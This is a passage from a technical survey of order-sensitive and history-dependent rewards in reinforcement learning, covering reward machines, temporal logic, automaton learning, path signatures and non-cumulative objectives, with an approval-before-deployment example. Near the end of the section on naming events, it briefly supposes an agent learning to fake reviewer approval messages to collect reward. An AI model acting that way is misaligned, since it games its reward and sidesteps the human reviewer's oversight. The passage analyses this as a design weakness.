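The resulting ranking is still not quite what a supervisor would want, because it puts deploying twice without approval (BB) above deploying once and getting approval late (BA). Under memorylessness, ranking AB above AA means that deployment is the better final step whatever the first step was, so BB must also rank above BA. This restriction is why the multipliers can produce only 12 of the 24 rankings.

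We can also calculate what happens when two neighbouring events trade places in a longer trajectory:

$$u(A\cdot B\cdot\tau)-u(B\cdot A\cdot\tau)=(m_A-1)\,r_B-(m_B-1)\,r_A$$

The remaining trajectory τ cancels, and anything earlier only multiplies the difference by a positive number. The better order of two neighbouring events is therefore the same wherever they occur. The cook with one pan needs washing to come before dessert when the fish has already been cooked, but after dessert when the fish comes last. Multipliers cannot express that preference. (Without continuity, the multipliers become matrices. The order in which one multiplies matrices can matter, so the cancellation can fail in the lower-priority entries.)

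Multipliers can rank the rising path above the falling path while keeping the stage values as rewards. If the stage worth 1 multiplies everything after it by 1.5 and the other multipliers are 1, the rising path scores 4 + 1 + 1.5 × 20 = 35 and the falling path scores 4 + 9 + 5 + 1 + 1.5 × 6 = 28. This ranking is correct, but the multiplier doesn't represent a preference for improvement, because replacing the 1 in the rising path with a 4 lowers its score from 35 to 28. An agent would therefore have an incentive to seek out the low point.

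### When the values stay finite

The reward at each step is weighted by the product of all the earlier multipliers. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value and no multiplier exceeds some β below 1, the total cannot exceed R/(1 − β) in absolute value, however long the trajectory is. The total can also stay bounded when some multipliers are larger than 1, if others compensate. With finitely many possible transitions, it stays bounded if the product of the multipliers around every cycle is below 1.

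Tripling after each approval fails this test when the agent can ask for approval repeatedly. Getting two approvals before deploying scores 27, and every further approval triples the score again, so an agent without a deadline always gains by postponing deployment to get another approval.

Multipliers below 1 can also favor putting approval first if the rewards are negative. Suppose approval (A) has a reward of −1.2 and halves all later rewards, while deployment (B) has a reward of −1 and multiplies later rewards by 0.9. Then AB scores −1.7, AA −1.8, BB −1.9 and BA −2.08. But an agent that may stop immediately can score 0, which is higher than all four.

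In random environments, the expected total reward can be infinite even when the total is finite in almost every trajectory. Suppose each step earns 1 point and multiplies all later rewards by 5 with probability 1/4 and by 0.5 otherwise. The product of the multipliers shrinks towards zero in almost every trajectory, but its expected value grows by a factor of 1.625 per step.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh assume that the values they need exist. Bowling and colleagues limit γ(t) to at most 1 and avoid infinite totals by comparing policies' totals after every sufficiently large number of steps. Silviu Pitis argued for discount factors above 1 in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), but left it to future work to confirm that the classic convergence results still hold.

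### Risk and competing objectives

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate consider agents with several reward functions and a fixed discount factor. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce an objective's ranking of policies only if a fixed weighted sum of the separate rewards gives the same ranking. This excludes, for example, ranking policies by the smaller of two expected total rewards.

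If two Markov rewards rank all infinite trajectories in the same way and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return must equal the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus a constant. A developer who wants a risk-averse agent therefore cannot find another Markov reward whose return is, for example, the logarithm of the original return.

The best choice may depend on rewards already received. Suppose an agent maximises the expected square root of its total points, and must choose between a certain 5 points and a 50% chance of 11. If it has earned nothing so far, the certain 5 points are better (2.24 against 1.66), but if it already has 100 points, the gamble is slightly better (10.27 against 10.25). The agent has to remember its earnings, so these preferences violate memorylessness.

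This need for memory has little to do with order, though. When outcomes are certain, the square root of a return ranks any two trajectories exactly as the return does. Skalse and Abate show that Markov rewards have limitations beyond those involving order, but their examples don't strengthen the case for making reward models sensitive to order.

### Which formalisms include which

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al.) compares 17 formalisms for specifying an objective. One formalism includes another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Reward machines include Markov rewards, because a reward machine with a single internal state is a Markov reward. Functions that assign a number to each whole trajectory include both.

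Linear temporal logic can express requirements about order directly, such as "no deployment until approval". It and reward machines can each express some preferences that the other can't. A formula is either true or false of a trajectory, so it can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment. For example, a formula could accept AB and reject the other runs, but not also rank AA above BB.

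When an objective is written in logic, a tiny risk can be decisive over an infinite run. If a policy has a small fixed chance of an unapproved deployment at every step, it will almost certainly make one eventually, so it satisfies "never deploy without approval" with probability 0. Without that chance, the probability is 1. A discounted reward machine would give the two policies nearly the same value if the chance per step were small enough.

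Surprisingly, an arbitrary function of a single discounted return is as expressive as an arbitrary function of the trajectory, because the return can encode the sequence of events. With γ = 0.1 and rewards of 1 for A and 2 for B, AB has a return of 1.2 and BA has a return of 2.1. The digits of a longer trajectory's return list its events in order, so a function of the return could recover that order. Computers store numbers with finite precision, as Subramani and colleagues acknowledge, and ordinary floating-point numbers hold only about 16 decimal digits.

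The comparison covers only stationary policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. This limits what it shows about order, because agents may need to remember what they have done. Suppose one policy produces AA or BB with equal probability, and another produces AB or BA with equal probability. Both choose A half the time at each step, so their expected discounted visits are identical. A reward machine that rewards only AB can distinguish the two policies, but a ranking based on expected visits cannot. Such rankings are near the top of the hierarchy for stationary policies, but Subramani and colleagues note that once policies can use history, these rankings can no longer express every preference that reward machines can.

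Representing order alone gives little reason to use anything more expressive than a function of the whole trajectory. When only finitely many trajectories are possible, preferences among lotteries must violate continuity or independence if such a function cannot represent them. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive formalisms are impractical to optimise in general.

### Whether memorylessness is a reasonable requirement

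One argument for axioms of this kind is that choices should stay consistent as time passes. Bowling and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days but, when day 100 arrives, abandons that plan and takes the $100.

Caring about the past does not cause this problem. Someone who plans to deploy if the reviewer approves and wait otherwise can still want to follow that plan once the reviewer answers. Bowling and colleagues define sequential consistency as having the same preference between continuations whether the history before them is merely possible or has already happened. They note that it follows from independence alone, so it doesn't require memorylessness.

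An agent may even need memory to act consistently. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concerns agents that combine objectives with different discount factors. Suppose an agent sums two objectives, discounted by 0.5 and 0.9 per step. Option X adds 10 to the first and option Y adds 8 to the second, so X is better if the agent chooses now. If it chooses one step later, their present values are 5 and 7.2, so Y is better. An agent that restarts both discounts at every step will plan to choose Y but choose X when the time comes. To keep to its plan, it must know how much time has passed.

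The other argument for memoryless preferences is that they make planning easier. Dynamic programming stores one value for each state, which works only if the best continuation doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that, with memoryless preferences and a Markov environment, some optimal policy uses only the current state. Without these conditions, the agent might have to plan separately for every history. This is a strong practical reason to want memoryless preferences, but not evidence that people have them or should.

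Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also defend the axiom directly. They find it reasonable that a state containing everything relevant to predicting the future should also contain everything needed to compare possible futures. This is the weakest step in the case for memorylessness. A reviewer's approval of a change has no effect on whether the new code will crash, so a state can predict crashes perfectly without recording the approval. People who disagree about order disagree about whether that omitted fact should affect the evaluation, and the axiom assumes that it should not. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues more generally that expressing a goal as a Markov reward forces it to obey all five axioms, and that we have to ask whether this is always appropriate.

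Memorylessness is better understood as a condition on the state than as a requirement of rationality. It applies only to histories that end in the same state, so including the approval in the state removes the conflict. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state when preferences depend on it.

*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) works out how much information about the past is enough for problems with a fixed end. It assumes that preferences are consistent over time but lets them depend on the full history. It merges two histories if they share the same current physical state, the person is indifferent between them whatever plan follows, and they remain equivalent after any further step. This gives the smallest addition to the state that still allows these preferences to be evaluated step by step, and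 under further conditions on the available choices it also supports dynamic programming. For a supervisor who cares only whether approval came before deployment, the same approach adds whether the change has approval and whether the agent has already deployed without it. Other preferences could require much more, up to the entire history.

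## Recording the history in the state

Adding the approval to the deploying agent's state was enough to keep the total reward a plain sum. In longer tasks, it is harder to work out by hand what to add to the state. Since the 1990s, researchers have developed ways to derive these additions from a description of what earns a reward.

### Rewards for temporal formulas

*Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) defines decision processes with non-Markovian reward, which differ from Markov decision processes only in that the reward can depend on the history. Nobody can list a reward for every possible history, so the paper attaches rewards to formulas in a temporal logic, which adds operators about time to "and", "or" and "not". The paper's operators refer only to the present and past, because an agent should usually earn rewards for what has already happened. They include "previously",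 "once" (now or at some earlier time) and "since".

The rule "deploy only after approval" fits a pattern that they call eventual response:

$$\text{deploy}\ \wedge\ \text{once}(\text{approve})$$

The formula "deploy and once(approve)" is true when the agent is deploying now and approval has happened. If the formula carries a reward of 1, the agent earns 1 point at every step where it is true. An unapproved deployment earns no reward from this formula, but it isn't penalised either. To penalise it, we can give a reward of −10 to the formula "deploy and not once(approve)".

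The English sentence leaves open whether one approval covers every later deployment; under this formula, it does. If each deployment needs its own approval, the formula has to be "deploy, and previously (no deployment since approval)", which rewards only the first deployment after each approval. Bacchus and colleagues also give formulas for goals that an agent must reach within k steps of a request, which would suit approvals that expire.

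They work backwards from the reward to find what the state must record. A deployment's reward depends on whether "once(approve)" was true one step earlier. It was true if approval happened at that step or "once(approve)" was already true before it. Each earlier step depends on the same condition, so one yes-or-no label on each state is enough. If the reward instead requires approval exactly three steps before deployment, the state must record whether approval happened at each of the last three steps, which gives 2³ = 8 possible combinations. A delay of n steps gives 2ⁿ.

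Bacchus and colleagues prove that their algorithm turns any problem with a reward of this kind into an equivalent Markov decision process with labelled states. The conversion preserves the transition probabilities and the rewards that trajectories earn, so an optimal policy for the labelled process is also optimal for the original problem.

### A reward machine for the deploying agent

Reward machines store the same information in a form that is easier to draw and to program. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines a machine with a finite set of states, a starting state and possibly some terminal states. At each step, the machine takes as input the events that have just happened, moves to its next state and outputs a reward. A separate labelling function identifies those events from what the agent just did.

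For the deploying agent we need two events, approval and deployment. Before the first deployment, the only relevant fact about the past is whether approval has happened, so we need two states for that and one for the end of the task. The remaining work is to fill in what each event does in each state:

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | neither | No approval | 0 |
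| No approval | approval | Approved | 0 |
| No approval | deployment | Finished | −10 |
| Approved | approval or neither | Approved | 0 |
| Approved | deployment | Finished | 1 |

On Monday the machine reads approval and then deployment, and pays 0 and then 1. On Tuesday it reads deployment first, pays −10 and stops, so the late approval earns nothing. (The designer must also decide what to do if both events occur in the same step. The cautious choice is to treat this as an unapproved deployment.)

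If the agent makes many deployments and each needs its own approval, we can send the machine back to "No approval" after every deployment instead of to "Finished". The machine then has two states and never stops.

### Combining the machine with the environment

Pairing each environment state s with each machine state u gives a larger process called the product. When the agent takes action a, the environment moves to s′ with the same probability as before. The event then moves the machine deterministically from u to u′. The reward depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so it is Markovian in the product. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that any policy has the same expected discounted return in the product as in the original task.

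Standard reinforcement learning methods therefore apply. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate q of the return that follows each action, and after every step moves it a fraction α of the way towards what the agent has just observed. In the product, the only change is that the estimate also depends on u:

$$q(s,u,a)\leftarrow q(s,u,a)+\alpha\Big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}q(s',u',a')-q(s,u,a)\Big]$$

When the machine reaches a terminal state, the term for later rewards drops out.

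It is not enough to use the machine only for calculating rewards. The agent must see the machine's state as well. Suppose that each request for approval succeeds, takes one step and leaves the agent idle again, and that γ = 0.9. An agent that sees the machine's state requests approval and then deploys, for a return of 0.9. An agent that sees only "idle" has to use the same probabilities before and after approval. If it requests approval with probability p and otherwise deploys, its expected return is

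$$(1-p)\left(-10+\frac{0.9p}{1-0.9p}\right)$$

The fraction is never more than 9, so the return is never positive. This agent does best by setting p = 1, which means requesting approval forever and never deploying. In the coffee example by Gaon and Brafman, a robot that ignores the history may likewise learn always to make coffee or never to make it, depending on how often people ask and how large the penalty is for making it.

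The value estimate fails for a related reason. Deploying from the idle state is worth −10 before approval and 1 after it. A single estimate for both situations settles near an average, which is −4.5 if half the deployments in training had approval. An agent that relies on this estimate will avoid deploying even when it has approval.

The machine's state is not enough on its own either, as *Provably Efficient Exploration in Reward Machines with Low Regret* (2024) points out. An agent that knows only that the change has approval does not know which screen it is on or whether the server is reachable. Recent work such as *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) therefore defines the policy on pairs of environment and machine states. A language model that reads its full transcript before every action already has the history, but it still has to learn which parts matter.

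Access to the machine can also speed up learning. After each action, a method from Toro Icarte and colleagues calculates the reward the machine would have given in each of its other states, and trains the agent on those cases too. An agent that deploys without approval then learns from one attempt that this loses 10 points and that the same deployment with approval would have earned 1. With tabular Q-learning, this method still converges to an optimal policy. Another of their methods trains a separate policy for each move between machine states and can settle on a worse solution. In their office example, an agent trained this way goes to the nearest coffee machine, even if a different one would make the whole trip to the office shorter.

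### How much memory order requires

The size of the machine depends on what it has to record. Suppose a task has n stages, each happening at most once. If only one order is acceptable, the machine can track how far the agent has got, which takes n + 1 states. If the stages can come in any order but the machine must record which ones are complete, it may need a state for every subset of stages, or 2ⁿ states. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a small example in which an agent fetches coffee and mail in either order and then goes to the office. Their machine has four states before the end: neither, coffee only, mail only and both.

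Remembering the order of all completed stages takes many more states. The machine needs one state for each possible sequence of completed stages, and there are n!/(n − k)! sequences of k stages chosen from n. Summing over k from 0 to n gives 1 + 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 326 states for five stages.

| What the machine remembers | States for 5 stages | States for 10 stages | Product with 1,000 environment states, 10 stages |
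|---|---|---|---|
| Progress through one fixed order | 6 | 11 | 11,000 |
| Which stages are complete | 32 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| The order of all stages so far | 326 | 9,864,101 | about 9.9 billion |

The last row is rarely necessary. To check prerequisites, the machine only has to track which stages are complete, and it can apply any penalty immediately. So 2ⁿ states are enough for any set of prerequisites. Fewer are enough if the machine doesn't count stages that come too early. For example, two independent sequences of five stages each need 6 × 6 = 36 states instead of 1,024. The machine has to keep the full order only if the order of earlier stages changes the reward for later ones, as it might when a judge gives every complete ordering its own score.

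These numbers also overstate the storage needed, since 24 bits are enough to label 9,864,101 states. The number of states is a problem because an agent may have to learn what to do in each one.

Reward machines have finitely many states, so they cannot express some rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that they cannot count without limit. Suppose approvals accumulate and each deployment uses one up. A machine with states for 0 to 20 unused approvals fails once the agent has 21. A pushdown automaton adds a stack, which can keep such a count, and *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this idea to rewards.

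### Learning the machine from rewards

So far the designer has known the rule and written the machine. If the rule is unknown but the agent receives rewards that follow it, an algorithm can try to reconstruct the machine from experience.

Two histories need different machine states if some continuation earns different rewards after one than after the other. The deploying agent has earned 0 points after either one idle step or one approval. If it deploys next, it gets −10 after the idle step and 1 after the approval, so these histories need different states. Every continuation earns the same rewards after one approval as after two, so those histories can share a state.

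Angluin's L\* algorithm does this systematically with two kinds of query. A membership query returns the output that follows a particular sequence of events. An equivalence query checks whether the current guess at the machine is correct and, if not, returns a counterexample (a sequence on which the guess fails). The number of queries grows polynomially with the size of the smallest correct machine and the length of the counterexamples.

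An agent in the world has no teacher to ask, so Rens and Raskin, in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, have it answer membership queries by acting until it has produced the requested events and then recording the rewards. In place of equivalence queries, the agent uses its current guess until a reward contradicts it. They tested this on a treasure hunt in which the agent has to find a map, buy equipment or hire a guide, reach the treasure and sell it to a jeweller. The algorithm recovered the correct machine in every trial. Over 2,000 actions using what it had learned, the agent scored 1,459 points on average when 5% of its actions failed, and 495 when 25% did. An agent that acted at random scored about −1,800.

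The result shows that the learned machine can be used for planning, but random action is a weak baseline. Rens and Raskin also did not count the actions spent answering membership queries, let the agent restart the task whenever necessary, and gave it a correct model of how its actions affect the environment.

Gaon and Brafman's agent had no such model, and their results are less encouraging. In one task, a robot on a 5 × 5 grid earned a reward for picking fruit only if it had already cleaned up two stains. They compared L\* with EDSM, an algorithm that starts from a tree of recorded histories and merges branches that appear equivalent. Both algorithms supplied machine states to R-max, a reinforcement learning algorithm that explores by assuming that unfamiliar actions earn high rewards.

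With the correct automaton, R-max found the optimal policy after about 2 million steps. With EDSM, it reached a reasonable but suboptimal policy after about 8 million. With L\*, or without any memory, it made little progress in 25 million steps. The robot often couldn't produce the sequences that L\* queried, and after a limited number of failed attempts the program recorded the answer as "no reward". L\* therefore learned from false answers and built a large automaton that fitted the particular map.

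In a simpler test, where the agent only chose among buttons and could produce any sequence at will, L\* did better than EDSM. Gaon and Brafman prove that their L\* method eventually finds an optimal policy if some finite automaton can track the features of the history that determine the reward, and the agent never stops exploring. The robot experiment suggests that this can take too long to be useful.

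Other work, such as *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2020), learns automata from rewards. An automaton can also generate preferences between trajectories, but comparisons provide less information than a reward at every step.

### Noisy rewards

Exact methods have trouble when the same history earns different rewards on different occasions. If an approved deployment receives a reward of 1.0 one day and 0.9 the next, no ordinary reward machine matches both observations. If the events recorded before the two deployments differ in some irrelevant way, a learner may attribute the change in reward to that difference and add unnecessary states.

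*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025; the long version of a 2022 conference paper) uses reward machines in which each transition gives a random reward from a fixed distribution. Its learning algorithm assumes a known limit on the noise. It searches for a one-state machine whose average rewards are all within that limit of the observed rewards, then for a two-state machine, and so on until it finds one that fits.

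They tested the algorithm on a mining task in which the agent must find equipment, then ore, and then take the ore to market, where prices vary. Over 10 runs, the algorithm reached the optimal policy faster than a method that replayed each conflicting trajectory 20 times and averaged the rewards. An earlier method that assumes no noise kept producing larger machines until it ran out of time. When they removed the noise, all three did equally well.

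The algorithm works only if the noise is too small to hide real differences. It cannot separate a reward that varies between 0.1 and 0.2 from one that varies between 0 and 1, even though their averages are 0.15 and 0.5. That noise condition seems reasonable for a sensor with a known margin of error, but human ratings have no guaranteed limit on their error. If the penalty for a wrong order is small compared with the disagreement between raters, the algorithm may merge histories that it should keep apart.

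### Naming the events

For all but the simplest of these machines, someone must first decide which events matter. If the labelling function outputs "message from reviewer" for both approvals and rejections, no machine that reads those labels can enforce the rule, however many states it has.

Krug and Neider (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, try to remove this requirement. Their machines read the environment's state directly and change their own state when the environment's state satisfies a formula, such as "x is at least 5 and less than 6". One version of their algorithm learns the numbers in these formulas together with the machine. In the main experiment, a robot on an office floor has to visit one room, then another, and then return to its starting point, for rewards of 1, 2 and 10.

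On a grid of 15 × 11 positions, their methods reached a scaled score of 1, the best possible, while ordinary Q-learning scored far lower. When positions could vary continuously, the methods did well but not optimally. For one room, the learned boundaries differed from the true ones by at most about 0.002 units.

They also trained a standard deep network that received the last 100 states as input, which should have been enough to cover the task, but it still did worse than the methods with machines. Corazza and colleagues got a similar result with a network that received the last 200 events. Networks of this kind can therefore have the history available and still lack a useful summary of it. Neither experiment tests large pretrained sequence models, which might extract the summary much more easily.

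Krug and Neider's approach works because a room is a rectangle in the robot's coordinates, though the designer still has to choose the general form of the formulas. No formula that simple can identify "the reviewer approved this change" in the text of a conversation or "the cup is clean" in the pixels of a video, so someone has to build or train a detector for such events.

A detector's mistakes can then last for the rest of the trajectory. Suppose a detector wrongly reports approval in 1% of steps, independently at each step. After 50 steps without real approval, there is a 39% chance that the machine has moved to "Approved", where it will stay and reward an unapproved deployment. If the detector also misses one in twenty real approvals, an agent that always gets approval once before deploying earns only 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points on average instead of 1. During training, an agent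 could also learn to earn the reward by writing messages that resemble an approval, without involving the reviewer.

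## Scoring a whole trajectory without adding up rewards

Labelled states and reward machines add memory to the state so that the score can still be a sum. Another approach applies a different function to the whole trajectory, such as its highest or lowest stage value. Such a function can still ignore order, since the highest stage value, for example, is 9 on both the rising and the falling path.

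### Non-additive scores that still ignore order

Order-blind scores are the symmetric functions of the stages, which depend only on how often each stage occurs. The sum is one of many. The table applies ten other scores to the two paths:

| Score | Rising path | Falling path | Can some rearrangement change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 9 | 9 | no |
| Minimum | 1 | 1 | no |
| Mean | 5 | 5 | no |
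| Variance | 6.8 | 6.8 | no |
| Product | 1,080 | 1,080 | no |
| Average of peak and end | 7.5 | 7.5 | yes |
| Maximum, discounted by 0.9 per step | 6.56 | 8.10 | yes |
| Minimum, discounted by 0.9 per step | 0.90 | 0.73 | yes |
| Largest fall from a running peak | 3 | 8 | yes |
| Fitted slope | 1.2 | −0.4 | yes |

Psychologists have used the average of peak and end to model how people judge past experiences. That average is the same for both paths only because both end at 6. Moving the 9 to the end would raise the average to 9.

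The discounted maximum and discounted minimum rank the paths for reasons that have little to do with improvement. The discounted maximum multiplies each value by 0.9 for every step of delay and takes the largest result, so the path that peaks early scores higher. The rising path scores higher under the discounted minimum, but only because discounting shrinks the falling path's late 1 even further.

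To find the largest fall, we compare each stage with the highest stage up to that point. The rising path never drops more than 3 below its previous peak, while the falling path drops by 8, from 9 to 1. This score penalises decline but doesn't reward improvement, so a path that stays at 1 gets the best possible result, 0.

The fitted slope is the slope of the least-squares line through the five values $v_0,\dots,v_4$:

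$$\frac{-2v_0-v_1+v_3+2v_4}{10}$$

This score is a sum with weights that depend on the step number, so if the length is known in advance, adding a clock to the state is enough to express it. The score also gives an agent a reason to start badly. A clock isn't enough to express the largest fall. If it were, the scores of the two-step paths (1, 9) and (9, 1) would have the same total as those of (1, 1) and (9, 9), because both pairs have the same values at each step. But the largest falls total 8 for the first pair and 0 for the second.

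Symmetric scores can still solve problems that sums cannot. The supervisor who wants both machines inspected, in either order, can use the smaller of the two inspection counts as the score. This gives 1 to AB and BA and 0 to AA and BB, which no sum of per-state rewards can do, even if the rewards can depend on the time step.

### Counting which stage comes first

For a score that depends on order more directly, we can count how often one stage precedes another. For stages a and b, let

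$$N_{ab}(\tau)=\text{the number of pairs of positions } i<j \text{ with } s_i=a \text{ and } s_j=b$$

A score can then be a weighted sum of these ordered-pair counts. In x-a-x-b-x, the count for a before b is 1 and the count for b before a is 0. In x-b-x-a-x, the counts are reversed. Adding idle steps (x) doesn't change these counts, whereas a reward computed from a fixed number of consecutive steps can't distinguish the two orders once the gaps are long enough.

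If a and b are different stages, $N_{ab}+N_{ba}$ is the product of their visit counts, so all the information about order is in the difference $N_{ab}-N_{ba}$. We can compute $N_{ab}$ in one pass through the trajectory by keeping a running count of a and adding it to the total whenever b occurs. *FRUITS* (2023) gives the general recursion, which also handles triples and longer patterns in time proportional to the length of the trajectory.

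Ordered pairs work well for prerequisites when each stage happens once, because a designer can penalize any pair that occurs in the wrong order. They work less well when stages repeat. For example, the runs approve-deploy-deploy-approve and deploy-approve-approve-deploy have identical pair counts, but only the second starts with an unapproved deployment. Counting ordered triples distinguishes them, because only the first run contains an approval followed by two deployments.

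A weighted sum of pair counts can fail even when no event repeats, as the cook with one pan shows. Ranking fish-wash-dessert above fish-dessert-wash requires a higher weight on washing before dessert than on dessert before washing. Ranking dessert-wash-fish above wash-dessert-fish requires the opposite, so no set of weights produces both rankings. Discounted rewards failed on this example too, but giving a point for each of the two acceptable triples works.

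Statisticians who study rankings use the same features. *The Weighted Kendall and High-order Kernels for Permutations* (2018) represents a ranking by one yes-or-no entry for each ordered pair of items. With ten items, there are 45 pairs to order but 3,628,800 possible rankings. *On kernel methods for covariates that are rankings* (2016) finds that pair features miss a share of the differences between distributions over rankings that approaches 100% as the number of items grows. It describes richer features that record the order of larger groups of items.

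Path signatures extend ordered pairs in a systematic way. Give each kind of stage its own coordinate and raise that coordinate by 1 whenever the stage occurs, so that the trajectory traces a path through space. The signature, as *A Primer on the Signature Method in Machine Learning* (2016) defines it, is the collection of all iterated integrals of the path. These come in levels:

- Level 1 contains the total change in each coordinate, which here is the number of visits to each stage. An undiscounted per-state reward is a weighted sum of these.
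- Level 2 contains a double integral for each pair of coordinates. For two different stages, it equals $N_{ab}$.
- Level 3 does the same for triples, and so on.

The Lévy area is half the difference between $N_{ab}$ and $N_{ba}$. According to *Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023), a positive value suggests that the first variable typically comes before the second.

Under suitable conditions, a weighted sum of enough signature terms can approximate any continuous function of a path as closely as desired. *Signature Approach for Contextual Bandits with Nonlinear and Path-dependent Rewards* (2026) uses this result to model rewards that depend on a whole path. But each term needs a weight, and the number of terms grows quickly. With ten kinds of stage, there are 100 terms at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3.

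A score can also take the maximum over ordered pairs instead of adding them up. The largest fall, for example, is the maximum of $v_i-v_j$ over all positions $i<j$. *Tropical time series, iterated-sums signatures and quasisymmetric functions* (Diehl, Ebrahimi-Fard and Tapia, 2020) studies such scores and gives an example with sequences of the numbers 2, 4, 8 and 16. A small convolutional network that looks at two neighbouring numbers at a time can detect a 2 followed by a 16 only when they are adjacent. The maximum of $v_j-v_i$ over $i<j$ detects the pair at any distance, because it equals 14 exactly when a 2 comes before a 16.

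They also ran, in effect, a reordering test. They added the values 2, −3 and 16 to random noise at three random positions in a sequence of 100 numbers, either in that order or in a different one, and trained networks to tell the two cases apart. A network with a layer that takes a maximum over ordered triples needed 342 parameters and classified perfectly when the noise was small. A fully connected network with 5,762 parameters consistently did worse. The layer matched the task almost exactly, so the comparison shows that building in the right kind of order helps, but not that the layer has a general advantage over other networks.

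### Training an agent on such a score

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a sum of rewards, so they can't use a maximum or a largest fall directly. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, convert the problem into one that these algorithms can solve. Suppose the environment gives rewards $\tilde r_0,\tilde r_1,\dots$ and we want to maximise the expected value of some function f of the full list. Write $F_k$ for the value of f on the first k rewards, with $F_0=0$. Their method replaces each reward with the change it makes to this value:

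$$r_t=F_{t+1}-F_t$$

To calculate this change, the agent needs some information about earlier rewards. The method stores it in a memory variable $h_t$, which is added to the state and updated after every step. If f is the minimum, $h_t$ is the lowest reward so far, and each new reward after the first is $\min(0,\tilde r_t-h_t)$. With stage values as the original rewards, the rising path earns 4, −3, 0, 0, 0 and the falling path earns 4, 0, 0, −3, 0. Both add up to 1, the lowest stage value on each path.

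The returns match because the changes telescope, as rewards for progress do. But here the final value of f can still depend on everything that happened, so no information about order is lost. Nägele and colleagues prove that any policy has the same expected return in the converted problem as in the original, so the best policies are also the same. This holds without discounting. Discounting the new rewards by 0.9 would give 1.3 for the rising path and 1.81 for the falling path, which would accidentally make an order-blind objective sensitive to order.

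An agent may need this memory even if the order of rewards doesn't matter. In their two-step example, the agent first receives 1 or −1 with equal probability, then chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. The agent aims to maximise the expected minimum of the two rewards. After a 1, the gamble is better (0.7 against 0). After a −1, the certain 0 is better, because the minimum is already −1 and the gamble can only lower it. An agent that remembers the first reward gets an average minimum of −0.15, while an earlier method without this memory always picks the certain 0 and averages −0.5. Much of that gap is due to the earlier method's poor choice, since always gambling would average −0.2 without any memory.

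Nearly all the objectives that Nägele and colleagues consider are unaffected by the order of the rewards. The exception is the highest running total, which they use when an agent searches for the best state. If the rewards are the changes in stage value, this objective equals the best value reached minus the starting value, which is 5 on both paths. It can depend on the order of the changes, but not on the order of the stages after the start.

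For this objective, the memory stores the gap between the best value so far and the current one. If it also stores the largest gap so far, and we penalize the agent by any increase in that largest gap, the total penalty equals the largest fall. The rising path loses 3 points at its first drop and nothing later, while the falling path loses 4 points at each of its two drops. The conversion therefore works just as well for order-sensitive scores, and the designer still has to choose which score to use.

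In one of their experiments, an agent learned to invest in 11 stock market sectors. Its objective was the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean gain divided by the standard deviation of the gains and doesn't depend on their order. The agent reached an average ratio of 13.33 over the training years, compared with 10.51 for an agent trained on a standard step-by-step approximation. On later test years, their ratios were 0.51 and 0.53 respectively. The method optimised its objective better, but both agents had overfitted to the training years.

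*Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) works backward from the end of the trajectory and keeps a fixed number of statistics about the rewards still to come, which avoids adding memory to the state. For the mean, these statistics are the number of remaining rewards and their sum. The paper lists several scores that can be calculated this way: the discounted sum, minimum, maximum, range, mean, variance, k-th largest reward and log-sum-exp (a smooth version of the maximum). It excludes the median and the semivariance because they can't be calculated exactly from any fixed number of running statistics.

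Of the listed scores, only the discounted ones depend on the order of events, but the framework allows other order-sensitive scores. The largest fall requires only two statistics (the lowest value still to come and the largest fall still to come), and the fitted slope requires three.

Keeping the original state limits what a policy can achieve when outcomes are random. In the two-step example, no policy that sees only the original state can average more than −0.2. Tang and colleagues leave a full treatment of random environments to future work. On the investment task, they report an average test Sharpe ratio of 1.12 over five runs, compared with 0.48 for the method by Nägele and colleagues. The standard deviations are 0.92 and 0.79, so the difference is only about 1.2 standard errors.

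### Combining the scores of reasoning steps

Language models often solve mathematical problems in written steps, and a process reward model scores each step. To use these scores to pick the best of several solutions, a developer needs a rule for combining each solution's step scores into one number. *VersaPRM* (2025) compares the minimum, the average and the last step's score. Other researchers multiply the scores. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier work in using the product for models that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for models that give other real-valued scores.

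The product and the minimum don't depend on the order of the step scores. Solutions with step scores of 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 both have a product of 0.162 and a minimum of 0.2. But a step's score usually depends on the steps before it, so reordering the steps can still change the result. Suppose a solution derives "x = 3" and then concludes "so 2x = 6", and both steps score 0.9. If we swap them, the conclusion comes before anything supports it, and a good model might give it 0.3, which would lower the minimum from 0.9 to 0.3.

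Reordering the step scores therefore doesn't change their minimum, but reordering the steps can, because the scoring model may score a step differently in a different context. If that model ignores context, the order of the steps has no effect on the minimum.

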